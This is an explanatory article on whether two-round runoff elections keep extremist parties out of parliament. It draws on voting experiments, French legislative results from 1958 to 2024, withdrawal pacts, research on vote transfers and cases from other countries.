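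In single-round elections, voters concentrated their votes on two candidates. If one of them was the centrist, supporters of the extremist on the side without a leading candidate had to vote for the centrist or waste their vote. In two-round elections, voters concentrated on three candidates, the centrist and both moderates, so extremists' supporters could always vote for the nearest moderate. The centrist won 67 per cent of the two-round elections held first in a series but 48 per cent of those held fourth, as voters learned from the results.

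Few participants looked as far ahead as the theory assumes. A voter at 7 would earn 19 euros if the moderate at 6 won, 17 if the centrist won and 13 if the moderate at 14 won. In a runoff between the two moderates, each was equally likely to win, so the voter would earn 16 euros on average. The voter should therefore have helped the centrist into the runoff for a certain 17 euros, but 80 per cent of the voters at 7, and at the matching position of 13, stayed with their favourite. Blais, Laslier and Van der Straeten found the same in a later paper, *Patterns of strategic voting in run-off elections*. Participants reasoned strategically when a candidate might win outright in the first round, but seldom worked backwards from the likely result of the second.

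## How have the Communists and the far right fared in French legislative elections?

The experimenters in Paris, Lille and Montreal gave each extremist about a fifth of the voters. The French Communist Party, which was close to Moscow for most of the Cold War, won about a fifth of the first-round vote in every legislative election from 1958 to 1978. The National Front, founded in 1972 and renamed the National Rally in 2018, won between 4 and 15 per cent from 1988 to 2017, and its share has since grown to a third.

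The table covers all seventeen elections since 1958. Votes are shares of the valid first-round vote, and seats are the totals after the second round. Every election except the one in 1986 used the two-round system.

| Year | Seats in the Assembly | Communist vote (%) | Communist seats | Share of seats (%) | National Front/Rally vote (%) | National Front/Rally seats | Share of seats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
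| 1958 | 579 | 18.9 | 10 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| 1962 | 482 | 21.8 | 41 | 8.5 | – | – | – |
| 1967 | 487 | 22.5 | 73 | 15.0 | – | – | – |
| 1968 | 487 | 20.0 | 34 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| 1973 | 490 | 21.4 | 73 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1978 | 491 | 20.6 | 86 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1981 | 491 | 16.2 | 44 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1986 (proportional) | 577 | 9.8 | 35 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 35 | 6.1 |
| 1988 | 577 | 11.3 | 27 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
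| 1993 | 577 | 9.2 | 24 | 4.2 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1997 | 577 | 9.9 | 35 | 6.1 | 14.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2002 | 577 | 4.8 | 21 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 577 | 4.3 | 15 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 577 | 6.9 | 10 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2017 | 577 | 2.7 | 10 | 1.7 | 13.2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 577 | – | – | – | 18.7 | 89 | 15.4 |
| 2024 | 577 | – | – | – | 33.2 | 142 | 24.6 |

The totals up to 2012 come from OPFH's *Elu-e-s à l'Assemblée nationale de 1945 à 2012* (2012), a count by the French government's observatory on gender parity. The 1958 total includes deputies from Algeria, then under French rule. The Communist figures for 2012 are those of the Left Front, an alliance that included the party. In 2022 and 2024 the Communists stood within broader left-wing alliances, so they had no separate vote share. The National Rally's 2024 figures include its allies.

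Published figures differ slightly, depending on how sources count overseas votes and allied candidates. For example, just after the first round in 2024, Fondation Robert Schuman (2024) put the National Rally and its allies at 33.34 per cent, slightly above the final figure.

### The isolation of the Communists in 1958

In 1956, under proportional representation, the Communists won about a quarter of the vote and about 150 seats. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and his government brought back two-round voting. That November, the Communists won 3.9 million votes and ten seats.

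Parties with similar support won far more seats than the Communists. In mainland France, according to Wikipedia's *1958 French legislative election*, the conservative Independents won 132 seats with 4.1 million votes, and the Socialists won 40 with 3.2 million. The Communists won one seat for every 388,000 first-round votes, compared with one for every 31,000 for the Independents.

The Communists did poorly in the second round. Their vote slipped to 3.7 million, so they seem to have attracted few supporters of eliminated candidates. The Socialists had backed de Gaulle's return, which the Communists opposed, and neither the Socialists nor the parties to their right wanted to help elect a Communist. One would expect these results if the Communist was the Condorcet loser in most constituencies, though the ballots are not enough to prove it.

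### How withdrawal pacts ended it

The Communists' isolation began to weaken in 1962, when the Socialist leader Guy Mollet said he would rather see a Communist elected than another Gaullist. Local withdrawals followed, and the Communists won 41 seats. In December 1966 the Communists and an alliance of Socialists and other non-Communist left-wingers signed a national agreement that in each constituency the left-wing candidate with fewer first-round votes would normally withdraw in favour of the other.

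Suppose 100 people vote in the first round in a constituency, and a Gaullist gets 38 votes, a Communist 26, a Socialist 22 and a centrist 14. If all four stay in the second round and nobody switches, the Gaullist wins. Now suppose the Socialist and the centrist withdraw. If 20 Socialist voters and three centrist voters back the Communist, eight centrist voters back the Gaullist and the rest abstain, the Communist wins by 49 to 46.

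In the first election under the pact, in 1967, the Communists' vote share rose by less than a point but their seats rose from 41 to 73. In 1978 they won 20.6 per cent of the vote and 86 seats, 17.5 per cent of the Assembly. The Communists and Socialists had quarrelled over their joint programme the year before, but their candidates still withdrew in each other's favour after the first round.

The pact helped the Socialists more than the Communists. In 1967 the non-Communist left won 118 seats with 18.8 per cent of the vote, while the Communists won 73 with 22.5 per cent. In 1973 the Socialists won 102 seats with 19.2 per cent, and the Communists again won 73, with 21.4 per cent. This was probably because Communist voters supported Socialists in the second round more reliably than Socialist and centrist voters supported Communists. A party far from the median voter could thus escape isolation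 but still be at a disadvantage because of its position.

The pact also did not protect the Communists from a swing to the right. After the strikes and riots of May 1968, their vote fell by only 2.5 points, but they lost more than half of their seats. By 1981 the Socialists had 37.5 per cent of the first-round vote and led the Communists almost everywhere, so the Communist candidate usually had to withdraw.

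### One vote share, two voting systems

The 1986 and 1988 elections come close to a controlled comparison of voting systems. In 1985, President François Mitterrand's Socialists expected to lose the next election and replaced the two-round system with proportional representation, using party lists in each *département* (roughly a county). Opponents accused Mitterrand of trying to split the right by letting the National Front into parliament.

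In 1986 the Front won 9.7 per cent of the vote and 35 seats, the most it held until 2022 (Gaudiaut, *Le nouveau visage de l'Assemblée nationale*). The mainstream right narrowly won the election and restored the two-round system. In 1988 the Front again won 9.7 per cent of the vote but only one seat. Its only deputy, Yann Piat, left the party within months.

Turnout fell by about 12 points, and the 1988 election took place just after Mitterrand had won a second term as president. But neither change is likely to explain a fall from 35 seats to one with the same share of the vote.

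The Communists lost far less than the National Front when France returned from proportional representation to two-round voting in 1988. They won 35 seats with 9.8 per cent of the vote in 1986, almost exactly the Front's result, and 27 seats with 11.3 per cent in 1988. In 2007 the two parties each won about 1.1 million votes, or 4.3 per cent, but the Communists won 15 seats and the Front none. The two-round system therefore penalises some parties called extreme more than others. The Communists had local strongholds, often with a Communist mayor, and allies who would vote for them in a second round, while the Front had few strongholds and almost no allies.

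### Why the National Front's votes did not become seats

Candidates can avoid the second round by winning outright in the first, but few do. In 1958, 1973, 1978 and 1993, between 87 and 92 per cent of mainland constituencies went to a second round, according to Fondation Robert Schuman's *Rightwing success and the appearance of an imperfect bipartisanship*. The National Front, later the National Rally, won no seats in the first round of a two-round legislative election until 2024, when it and its allies won 39.

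The Front also often failed to reach the second round. Fondation Robert Schuman calculated before the 2017 election that if 35 per cent of the electorate abstains, the 12.5 per cent threshold comes to about 20 per cent of the votes cast. The Front's national average was well below that, and its support was spread too widely for it to qualify in most constituencies.

When the National Front did reach the second round, it nearly always lost. It won one of more than 130 second-round contests in 1997 and two of 61 in 2012. The other parties mostly refused to deal with it, and their voters mostly preferred any other candidate. Where local politicians did cooperate, voters did not always follow. Around Marseille in 1988, mainstream right-wing candidates stood aside for the Front in several constituencies, but it lost them all, including the one where Jean-Marie Le Pen stood.

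Low turnout in legislative elections also hurt the National Front. Since 2002, France has held these elections a few weeks after the presidential election, and many supporters of defeated presidential candidates stay at home. In the May 2017 presidential runoff, Marine Le Pen won a majority in 45 constituencies and more than 45 per cent in 66 others. Her party hoped to win at least 15 seats in the legislative elections that followed, enough to form a parliamentary group, but won eight.

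To separate the effect of thinly spread support from that of the second round, it helps to compare the number of seats the party would have had in strict proportion to its first-round vote, the number of constituencies where it came first in that round, and the number of seats it won.

| Year | Seats in proportion to votes | Constituencies led in the first round | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 76 | about 20 | 8 |
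| 2022 | 108 | about 110 | 89 |
| 2024 | 192 | about 297 | 142 |

In 2017 most of the party's shortfall came from its support being thinly spread. With the same votes, it would have won only about 20 seats under plurality voting. In 2024 its first-round votes would have won an absolute majority of seats under plurality voting, and the second round halved that number. The second round therefore matters most when an extremist party is strong, although people might well have voted differently if there had been only one round.

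### The breakthrough of 2022

The National Rally won 89 seats in 2022, up from eight in 2017, although its share of the vote rose by only five and a half points. It contested 208 second rounds and won 43 per cent of them. In 2017 it had contested 120 and won one in fifteen. At that rate, it would have won about 14 seats in 2022. Most of the increase therefore came from winning a larger proportion of its second rounds.

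This was partly because the National Rally's candidates started with more votes, but also because their opponents' voters became less willing to unite against them. Macron's coalition gave no clear national instruction for runoffs between the National Rally and the left-wing alliance, and some of its politicians treated both as extremes. Jean-Luc Mélenchon told supporters on the left not to give the National Rally a single vote, but did not ask them to vote for Macron's candidates. An Ipsos survey suggested that about seven in ten of the coalition's first-round voters backed neither side in runoffs between the left and the National Rally.

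Deloy (2022), in *Élections législatives en France*, reports that only 47.32 per cent of registered voters took part in the first round in 2022, the lowest first-round turnout ever in a French legislative election. Turnout in the second round was 46.23 per cent, according to Fondation Robert Schuman (2022). Low first-round turnout meant that the threshold of 12.5 per cent of registered voters was equivalent to more than a quarter of the votes cast, so nearly all second rounds had two candidates. Two-candidate contests would normally have hurt the National Rally, but many of the people who might have voted against it did not vote.

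Attitudes to the party had also softened. In an annual survey for the newspaper *Le Monde*, about half of respondents called it a danger to democracy in early 2022, down from nearly six in ten in 2017. Marine Le Pen had spent a decade trying to make the party respectable, and had expelled her father from it in 2015.

It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, because voting instructions, abstention and attitudes affect one another. A party leader, for example, has less reason to call for a united front against a party that fewer voters fear. All three affect whether the majority opposed to a candidate turns out and votes for the other finalist.

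### Does keeping a party out make it stronger?

In 1997 the National Front won 3.8 million votes and one seat. Critics of the two-round system argue that such results feed the grievance the party thrives on. Its voters can conclude that the established parties have rigged the rules, and the party can attack every government without taking responsibility for anything. Balanant, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, deputies of the left and centre, add in their bill *Proposition de loi visant à instaurer le scrutin proportionnel* (2025) that the system makes people vote against what they fear most instead of for what they want.

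A party that loses a second round does so because more voters chose its opponent, and the same rule applies to every party. This justifies the result in each constituency but not the composition of the Assembly as a whole, because a party with 15 per cent of the vote everywhere would lose every seat even if no one strongly disliked it.

The voting record also does not fit well with the theory that shutting the Front out of parliament helped it grow. While it was shut out, its vote rose from 9.7 per cent in 1988 to 14.9 in 1997, fell to 4.3 in 2007 and recovered to 13.6 in 2012. Its fastest rise, from 18.7 per cent in 2022 to 33.2 in 2024, came after it had won 89 seats. Far-right parties have also grown in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, which use proportional representation.

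This evidence is far from decisive, because the National Front's vote also depended on immigration, the economy and rivals such as Nicolas Sarkozy, who attracted many of its supporters in 2007. Resentment at being shut out of parliament may have built up over decades and helped the party later. But letting a party in could also strengthen it, because seats bring speaking time, staff and experience.

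*Le Front national*, a scholarly volume on the party, explains that even a party with no seats in parliament receives public money in proportion to its first-round votes if it wins at least 1 per cent in at least fifty constituencies. The Front therefore had a financial reason to run candidates all over the country even when it expected to lose everywhere. A second part of the subsidy depends on how many members of parliament a party has, so the 2022 result greatly increased the party's income.

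### The debate on proportional representation

Supporters of the present system have long warned that proportional representation would help extremist parties. *Proportionnelle*, by the centre-left think tank Terra Nova, accepts that proportional voting would represent small and medium-sized parties more faithfully, whatever their politics, but argues that recent legislative elections also cast doubt on whether majority voting keeps extremist parties out.

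At the National Rally's present size, both proportional representation and the two-round system carry risks. Strict proportionality would have given the party about 50 more seats in 2024 than it won, but with a third of the vote it could not have won a majority alone. Under the two-round system it might have. According to the *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union*, some projections after the first round gave it an absolute majority, before its opponents withdrew many of their candidates.

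Balanant and colleagues, who include the former president François Hollande and the former prime minister Élisabeth Borne, propose a mixed system. Voters would elect 347 deputies in two rounds, as now, and cast a separate vote for a national list on the day of the first round. The other 230 seats would be used to bring each party's share of all seats up to its share of the list vote. For example, a party that won 20 per cent of the list vote, but whose constituency wins gave it only 15 per cent of all seats, would receive enough list seats to reach 20 per cent. To qualify, a list would need 4 per cent of the vote or three constituency wins.

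They argue that the last election produced a roughly proportional Assembly, but that deputies still behave as though one bloc must defeat the other because they expect the next election to use the same rules. The claim about seats is doubtful for the National Rally, which won 33 per cent of the vote but 25 per cent of the seats. They also dispute the charge that proportional representation causes instability, counting 47 governments in France since 1958, compared with 24 in Germany and 31 in Denmark.

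Portier, Wauquiez and colleagues (2025), mostly from the conservative Republicans, propose in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle contre la proportionnelle* to write the two-round system into the Constitution, so that an ordinary law could no longer change it. They argue that proportional representation would splinter the Assembly, give small coalition partners a veto and fill parliament with people voters do not know. They do not defend two rounds as a barrier to extremists, and they list "unnatural" second-round agreements among the causes of the political crisis, although the republican front relies on such agreements.

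In June 2025 one or more senators introduced a third proposal, a bill for single-round plurality voting, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi instaurant un mode de scrutin uninominal majoritaire* (2025). Under that rule, the first-round votes of 2024 would have given the National Rally and its allies a majority of seats.

None of these proposals has become law. The Assembly rejected full proportional representation in May 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à instaurer la proportionnelle intégrale au scrutin législatif*, 2021). In January 2025 the Senate adopted a resolution in favour of introducing proportional representation (Sénat, *Résolution appelant à l'introduction de la proportionnelle pour les élections législatives*, 2025), but a resolution does not change the law. François Bayrou, a long-standing supporter of reform, consulted the parties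 as prime minister in 2025 and lost office that September without passing a bill. LCP reported in December 2026 that the parties still disagreed about whether all or only some seats should be proportional.

As of late 2026, France's last general legislative election was in July 2024. The Assembly's term runs until 2029 unless the president dissolves it. Recent presidents have had legislative elections soon after taking office, but Linternaute's *Elections législatives 2027* (September 2026) described several possible dates, before or after the presidential vote.

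The parties are already preparing under the existing rules. In December 2026 the Greens' members were due to vote on an agreement with Mélenchon's party, La France insoumise. Raphaël Glucksmann, who wants proportional representation before any new legislative election, accused the agreement's negotiators of trading away positions on Ukraine and Europe for constituencies. He said such bargaining would be pointless under his reform.

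## What happens when a third candidate stays in the runoff?

A Condorcet loser is certain to lose a runoff only if there are two finalists. Suppose E has 38 votes in the first round, M has 33 and T has 29, and all of M's and T's supporters put E last. E would lose to either rival by 62 to 38. If all three qualify under the French rule and everyone votes as before, E wins the seat with 38 votes.

E's opponents can prevent E from winning if T withdraws, or if six of T's 29 supporters switch to M, who then wins by 39 to 38. Switching should be easy, because voters have just seen T finish third in the first round.

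### Races on either side of the threshold

*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) tests whether voters do switch by comparing French races in which the third candidate just reached the threshold of 12.5 per cent of registered voters with those in which the third candidate just missed it. Bordignon and colleagues used the same method on the Italian towns. Campaigns could hardly aim for the threshold, because reaching it depends on turnout as well as vote share, and polls of single constituencies are rare.

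Pons and Tricaud's 2017 working paper covers 7,257 races, 3,799 from the eight two-round National Assembly elections between 1978 and 2012 and 3,458 from the 2011 and 2015 local council elections. The third candidate passed the threshold in 1,215 races, but many withdrew, leaving three finalists in only 453. Near the threshold, about 55 per cent of those who qualified stayed in. To estimate the effect of a third candidate standing in the runoff, Pons and Tricaud therefore scaled up the differences between races where the third candidate just qualified and races where they just missed.

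*Expressive voting and its costs* (Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre, 2019) summarises published results showing that a third finalist raised turnout by 4.0 percentage points, reduced blank and spoiled ballots by 3.7 points, and cut the top two's combined vote by 6.9 per cent of registered voters. Some of the third candidate's voters would therefore have backed nobody in a two-candidate runoff, while others would have chosen one of the top two. The working paper put this second group at 45 to 73 per cent of the third candidate's vote.

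The losses fell mainly on the finalist closest to the third candidate, as the working paper's estimates show.

| Third candidate | Usual top two | Votes lost by each (% of registered voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Far right | Mainstream right and left | Mainstream right 4.9, left 1.6 |
| Left | Mainstream right and far right | Mainstream right 7.5, far right 2.0 |
| Mainstream right or centre | Left, and a candidate further right | Left 9.1, candidate further right 5.4 |

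Pons and Tricaud measured how often this changed the winner in races where the third candidate stood to the left or right of both rivals and belonged to the weakest of the three camps. The third candidate's presence cut the chance of winning for the finalist closer to them politically by 19.2 points, from about 66 per cent to about 46, so it changed the result in roughly one race in five. The beaten candidate stood between the other two and was probably the Condorcet winner, able to beat either of them alone. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 37 points, and one of the four estimation methods gave a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

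In most of these cases, no extremist wins. Near the threshold, the far right was more often the third candidate than the one that benefited. By staying in, it took votes from the mainstream right and helped the left. When a left-wing candidate stayed in against the mainstream right and the far right, the far right gained.

### Why so few voters switch

Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people would rather vote for their favourite than help decide who wins. Voters don't seem to stay with the third candidate because they overestimate the candidate's chances, since the effect was about as strong where that candidate's camp had trailed each of the other two by at least ten points. A wish to send politicians a message also seems an unlikely explanation, because voters with that motive should be more careful when the race is close, and the effect was no weaker in close races.

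In their model, even voters who think ahead can misjudge how many others will. In the example with E, M and T, six of T's supporters need to switch to M. If T's supporters expect everyone to cooperate, they may leave the switching to the six who mind M least. If two of those six vote for T anyway, M gets only 37 votes and E wins.

When one of the top two candidates came from the third candidate's own side of politics, party agreements usually led the third candidate to withdraw. Without such an agreement, third candidates rarely withdrew. In 2019, Pons and colleagues advised parties to extend these agreements across the main political divides, and many did so in 2024.

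### How 310 three-way runoffs became 89

On 9 June 2024, the National Rally came first in France's European Parliament elections with 31.3 per cent of the vote, while President Macron's list won 14.6 per cent. Macron dissolved the National Assembly that evening, and the first round of the parliamentary election followed on 30 June. According to *Parliamentary election in France, June-July 2024* (Taiclet, 2025), the short notice reduced the number of candidates by a third, to about 4,000. The left-wing parties formed an alliance, the New Popular Front, and ran a single candidate in 546 of the 577 constituencies.

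Turnout was 66.7 per cent, so a third candidate needed about 19 per cent of the votes cast to qualify, far less than in 2022. The New Popular Front won 28 per cent of the vote and Macron's alliance, Ensemble, won 20 per cent, both behind the National Rally. Three large blocs divided most of the vote and there were few minor candidates, so three candidates usually qualified for the runoff.

Candidates had won 76 seats outright in the first round, which left 501 for the second. Fondation Robert Schuman counted 304 possible three-way runoffs and five four-way ones, while Statista's *Configuration at the end of the 1st round of the legislative elections* gives 306 three-way runoffs. Eunews (2024), using data from *Le Monde*, gives a combined total of 311, consistent with Statista's 306 plus the five four-way runoffs, so the counts differ by only two.

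Candidates had until the evening of 2 July to withdraw. Taiclet counts 210 withdrawals, which left 89 three-way runoffs. An Agence France-Presse tally in Le Courrier de Guadeloupe gives slightly more than 210, including 127 from the left and 81 from Macron's camp. The true number was probably a little higher, because each withdrawal can turn at most one contest into a two-candidate runoff, and reducing the number of three-way runoffs from about 310 to 89 would therefore take at least 215.

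| Party or alliance | Candidates who withdrew | Withdrawals in its favour | Runoffs it then won against the National Rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Popular Front | 125 | 79 | 51 |
| Ensemble | 80 | 93 | 85 |
| The Republicans (conservative) | 3 | 29 | – |

The New Popular Front told its third-placed candidates to withdraw as soon as the results were in. Ensemble, Macron's alliance, gave its instructions later and less clearly, and some of its politicians refused to help candidates of France Unbowed (La France insoumise), Mélenchon's party. The Republicans gave no instruction, and one of their three withdrawals favoured the National Rally. The left therefore withdrew the most candidates, and Ensemble gained the most from the republican front.

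### The National Rally's record in the second round

Before the first round, an OpinionWay poll reported by Revue Politique et Parlementaire had the National Rally winning two-candidate runoffs by 55 to 45 against the left and 54 to 46 against Macron's alliance. On 7 July the party won only 93 of its 353 two-candidate runoffs, or 26 per cent. Gulf News' *How the far-right went from 1st to 3rd in France’s election* breaks down 319 of them by opponent, fewer than Taiclet's 353, perhaps because it leaves out smaller parties and independents.

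| Opponent | Two-candidate runoffs | National Rally wins | Share won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 152 | 62 | 41 |
| Macron's centre | 128 | 23 | 18 |
| Centre-right | 39 | 7 | 18 |

The National Rally and its allies had come first in 258 of the 501 undecided constituencies, and lost 154 of them. In 109 of those losses, a left-wing or centrist candidate in third place had withdrawn. In one example, from Wikipedia's *Results of the 2024 French legislative election in Ain*, the National Rally's Christophe Maître led with 39.4 per cent, ahead of the conservative Xavier Breton with 24.0 and the Socialist Sébastien Guéraud with 23.5. Guéraud withdrew, and Breton won the runoff by 56.5 to 43.5. To catch Maître, Breton needed to gain a net 42 votes for every 100 cast for eliminated candidates, and he gained about 77.

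The National Rally did much better in three-way runoffs when it had led the first round. It won ten of the 11 remaining three-way runoffs in which it had led. Those ten seats, the 93 from two-candidate runoffs and the 39 from the first round make up its total of 142.

These 11 seats are not a fair sample, because a third candidate may have been more likely to stay where the National Rally looked unbeatable. Still, they show how few three-way runoffs remained in which the party was ahead. In most of the others it was behind, so a split among its opponents did less harm. In one Côte d'Or constituency, according to Wikipedia's *Results of the 2024 French legislative election in Côte d'Or*, the National Rally came third in the first round with 25.8 per cent. The Socialist and the centrist both stayed in, and the Socialist won with 37.2 per cent while the National Rally finished third again.

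Pollsters did not foresee the scale of the defeat. Ifop (2024) projected 240 to 270 seats for the National Rally and its allies after the first round, and 210 to 240 on 4 July, after the withdrawals. Ipsos' *Elections législatives 2024* (2024) projected 175 to 205 on 5 July. They won at least 33 fewer seats than the low end of every projection, which suggests that more of their opponents united against them than had said they would.

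Turnout in the second round was 66.6 per cent, almost the same as in the first. Pons and Tricaud had found that people are less likely to vote when a third candidate is absent, so a fall would not have been surprising. The prospect of a National Rally government may have kept people voting.

### Measuring where the votes went

Ballots are secret, so nobody can directly observe how a voter moved between rounds. Voldoire, Chopin and colleagues (2024), in *Saddlepoint Monte Carlo and Its Application to Exact Ecological Inference*, estimated the transfers from official results at about 60,000 polling stations. For example, suppose a centrist won 200 first-round votes at each of two stations, which differ only in that a left-wing candidate who later withdrew had 100 votes at one and 300 at the other. If the centrist gets 280 votes at the first station and 440 at the second in the runoff, the 200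 extra left-wing voters produced 160 extra votes, a transfer rate of 80 per cent.

Voldoire and colleagues estimated how voters moved between rounds for all candidates and options at once, including abstention, by finding the transfer rates that best explain all the results in a constituency. Earlier methods simplified the probabilities to make the calculations manageable, which the team showed could distort the estimates. The new method still assumes that a candidate's supporters behave alike across a constituency. If left-wing voters in left-wing neighbourhoods are more willing to back a centrist than those elsewhere, the estimate will be wrong.

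The study covered 312 constituencies where the top three candidates came from the far right, the centre and the left. When the weaker of the centrist and left-wing candidates was out of the runoff, an average of 77.8 per cent of left-wing voters backed the centrist, but only 48.0 per cent of centrist voters backed the left-wing candidate. Centrist voters' support varied more between constituencies and depended on the left-wing candidate's party, averaging 51.0 per cent for Socialists and 40.6 per cent for candidates of France Unbowed, with 46 constituencies in each group.

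Two well-known politicians won after a rival withdrew, with vote transfers close to these rates. In Normandy, the former prime minister Élisabeth Borne trailed the National Rally by 36.3 per cent to 28.9 in the first round. About 82 per cent of the left-wing candidate's voters then backed her, although many on the left disliked her for raising the retirement age, and she won with 56.4 per cent. In the northern city of Amiens, about 53 per cent of the centrist's voters backed the left-winger François Ruffin, who won with 52.9 per cent.

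When the third candidate stayed in, far fewer of that candidate's voters switched to the stronger opponent of the far right, and almost never more than a quarter. In one exception, 62 per cent switched, but that candidate had tried to withdraw and missed the deadline. Many voters seem to wait for their candidate to withdraw before they switch. The share of votes moving between left and centre was no higher where the far right was stronger, although the risk of a far-right win was greater there.

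Surveys give similar results, with some differences. The table shows how first-round voters said they would vote, or had voted, when the National Rally faced a single opponent, alongside the estimates from polling stations.

| First-round vote | Opponent of the National Rally | Source | To the opponent (%) | To the National Rally (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centrist | Elabe, before the runoff | 62 | 6 | 32 |
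| Left | Centrist | Voldoire and colleagues | 78 | – | – |
| Left | Conservative | Elabe, before the runoff | 57 | 5 | 38 |
| Centre | Left | Voldoire and colleagues | 48 | – | – |
| Centre | Left | Ipsos, later survey | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| Conservative | Left | Ipsos, later survey | 21 | 56 | 23 |
| Conservative | Left | Ipsos, August 2024 | Under 30 | – | – |
| Conservative | Centrist | Ipsos, August 2024 | 53 | – | – |

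Left-wing voters were more willing to back centrists than Elabe's *Les Français et les élections législatives* (2024) had suggested two days before the runoff. Some who had planned to abstain may have changed their minds, and people may also misreport what they do. Voldoire and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent of François Bayrou's voters backed neither finalist in the 2007 presidential runoff, while an Ipsos exit poll put the share at 21 per cent. The August 2024 figures come from Taiclet. The later Ipsos survey measures how people would vote in a new election, not what happened in 2024.

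These rates explain why Macron's alliance won 85 of 93 runoffs after a withdrawal and the left won only 51 of 79. Suppose the National Rally has 40 votes, its main opponent has 32, and a third candidate with 28 withdraws. If the third candidate is left-wing and the opponent is a centrist, 78 per cent of the 28 votes go to the centrist and 6 per cent to the National Rally, and the centrist wins by about 54 to 42. If the third candidate is a centrist and the opponent is left-wing, 48 per cent go to the left and 21 per cent to the National Rally, which wins by 45.9 to 45.4.

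### Predicting the winner from party positions

*The Geometry of Alliances* (Omont, 2026), a student project at ETH Zürich, tested how far the parties' positions alone can explain the results in mainland France and Corsica. Predicting that the first-round leader would win was right in 64.2 per cent of the constituencies that went to a second round. Giving all the votes of each eliminated party to the nearest finalist on a left-right scale raised this to 71.2 per cent. Omont's full model reached 90.3 per cent, or 421 of 466.

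The model measures the distance between parties using experts' ratings of 15 features, such as hostility to Islam and disagreement within the party over immigration. It splits each eliminated party's votes among the finalists, giving closer ones a larger share. If one finalist is at a distance of 1 and the other at 1.5, the closer one gets about 84 per cent of the votes. If the more distant one is the sitting member of parliament, the model doubles that candidate's odds, and the closer one's share falls to about 72 per cent.

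The 90 per cent figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Omont set the model's sensitivity to distance from the 2017 and 2022 elections, but chose a bonus for sitting members that was larger than either election supported and close to the best value for 2024. Without any bonus, the model was right in about 85 per cent of cases. The party ratings for 2024 also appeared after the vote. The model leaves out abstention, and most of its mistakes are in close races.

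It also takes the list of finalists as given, so it explains what voters did after the withdrawals but not why candidates withdrew. Within those limits, the result suggests that voters moved to the less distant finalist in a fairly regular way, without an exceptional surge in anti-extremist feeling.

### How much was due to the rule, the pacts and the voters?

The 154 first-round leads that the National Rally and its allies lost give a rough idea of what made the difference.

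In 45 of the 154 seats where the National Rally led the first round but lost the runoff, no third-placed left-wing or centrist candidate had withdrawn. Nearly all of these runoffs had only two candidates from the start, and an ordinary two-candidate contest was enough to defeat the party. If it had lost only these seats, it would have won about 252 of the roughly 297 where it had led, 37 short of a majority and within the range Ifop projected before the withdrawals.

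The other 109 seats depended on party pacts. Few voters switch in a three-way runoff, so the National Rally would probably have won most of these seats, but not all, if the third candidates had stayed. The withdrawals reduced its total by up to 109 seats, more than the second round did by itself. They probably did not prevent an absolute majority, since all 109 would still have left the party 37 seats short, but that gap is too small to be sure.

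The pacts were necessary only because the French rule allows a third candidate to stay in the runoff. A top-two runoff would have excluded the same candidates automatically. Voters might have been less willing to transfer their votes without a withdrawal to prompt them, but the polling-station estimates cannot show whether this is true because they combine candidates who withdrew with those who failed to qualify.

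The rule and the pacts worked only because voters followed them. Under Omont's simple left-right rule, in which every centrist vote goes to the National Rally when it faces the left, the party would have won 201 seats, about 60 more than it did. The National Rally also received at least 40 per cent in 157 of the constituencies it lost, so its opponents could lose many seats if transfers changed modestly. In the later Ipsos survey, voters as a whole preferred a National Rally candidate to a left-wing one by 42 per cent to 38, and most conservatives would have voted for the National Rally.

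## Have runoffs kept extremists out of other national legislatures?

France has an unusual version of the two-round system, and its parties have long made withdrawal pacts, so its record may not apply elsewhere. The German Empire and Algeria elected whole parliaments in two rounds, and Hungary and Lithuania have used two rounds for some of their seats. In all four countries, opponents regarded at least one large or rising party as a danger to the state or to democracy. The table shows how these parties did in the constituencies that had runoffs, and leaves out seats that Hungary and Lithuania filled from party lists.

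| Election | Party | First-round vote (%) | Seats won outright | Seats won in runoffs | Share of these seats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1907 | Social Democrats | 28.9 | 29 | 14 | 10.8 |
| Germany 1912 | Social Democrats | 34.8 | 64 | 46 | 27.7 |
| Algeria 1991 | Islamic Salvation Front | 47.3 | 188 | Cancelled | 43.7 |
| Hungary 1998 | Justice and Life Party | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungary 2010 | Jobbik | 16.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
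| Lithuania 2024 | Dawn of Nemunas | 10.8 | 1 | 5 | 8.5 |

### The Social Democrats in the German Empire

German men aged 25 and over elected the Reichstag, the lower house of the imperial parliament, from 397 single-member constituencies. If no candidate won more than half of the vote, the top two competed in a runoff a week or two later, according to *Wahlen zum deutschen Reichstag 1871–1890* in the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

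The Social Democrats were Marxists who expected capitalism to collapse. From 1878 to 1890 the state banned their organisations and newspapers, though their candidates could still stand for election. Governments continued to treat them as revolutionaries after the ban ended. Their immediate demands included votes for women and an eight-hour day, which few people would call extreme now, and in 1918 their leaders helped to found a parliamentary democracy. The German case therefore shows how runoffs affect a party that its rivals fear, whether or not the fear is justified.

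The table combines official results with figures for the 1890s from *Elections to the Reichstag 1890–1912*, in the same archive.

| Year | Social Democratic vote (%) | Seats won | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 19.7 | 35 | 78 |
| 1893 | 23.3 | 44 | 92 |
| 1898 | 27.2 | 56 | 108 |
| 1903 | 31.7 | 81 | 126 |
| 1907 | 28.9 | 43 | 115 |
| 1912 | 34.8 | 110 | 138 |

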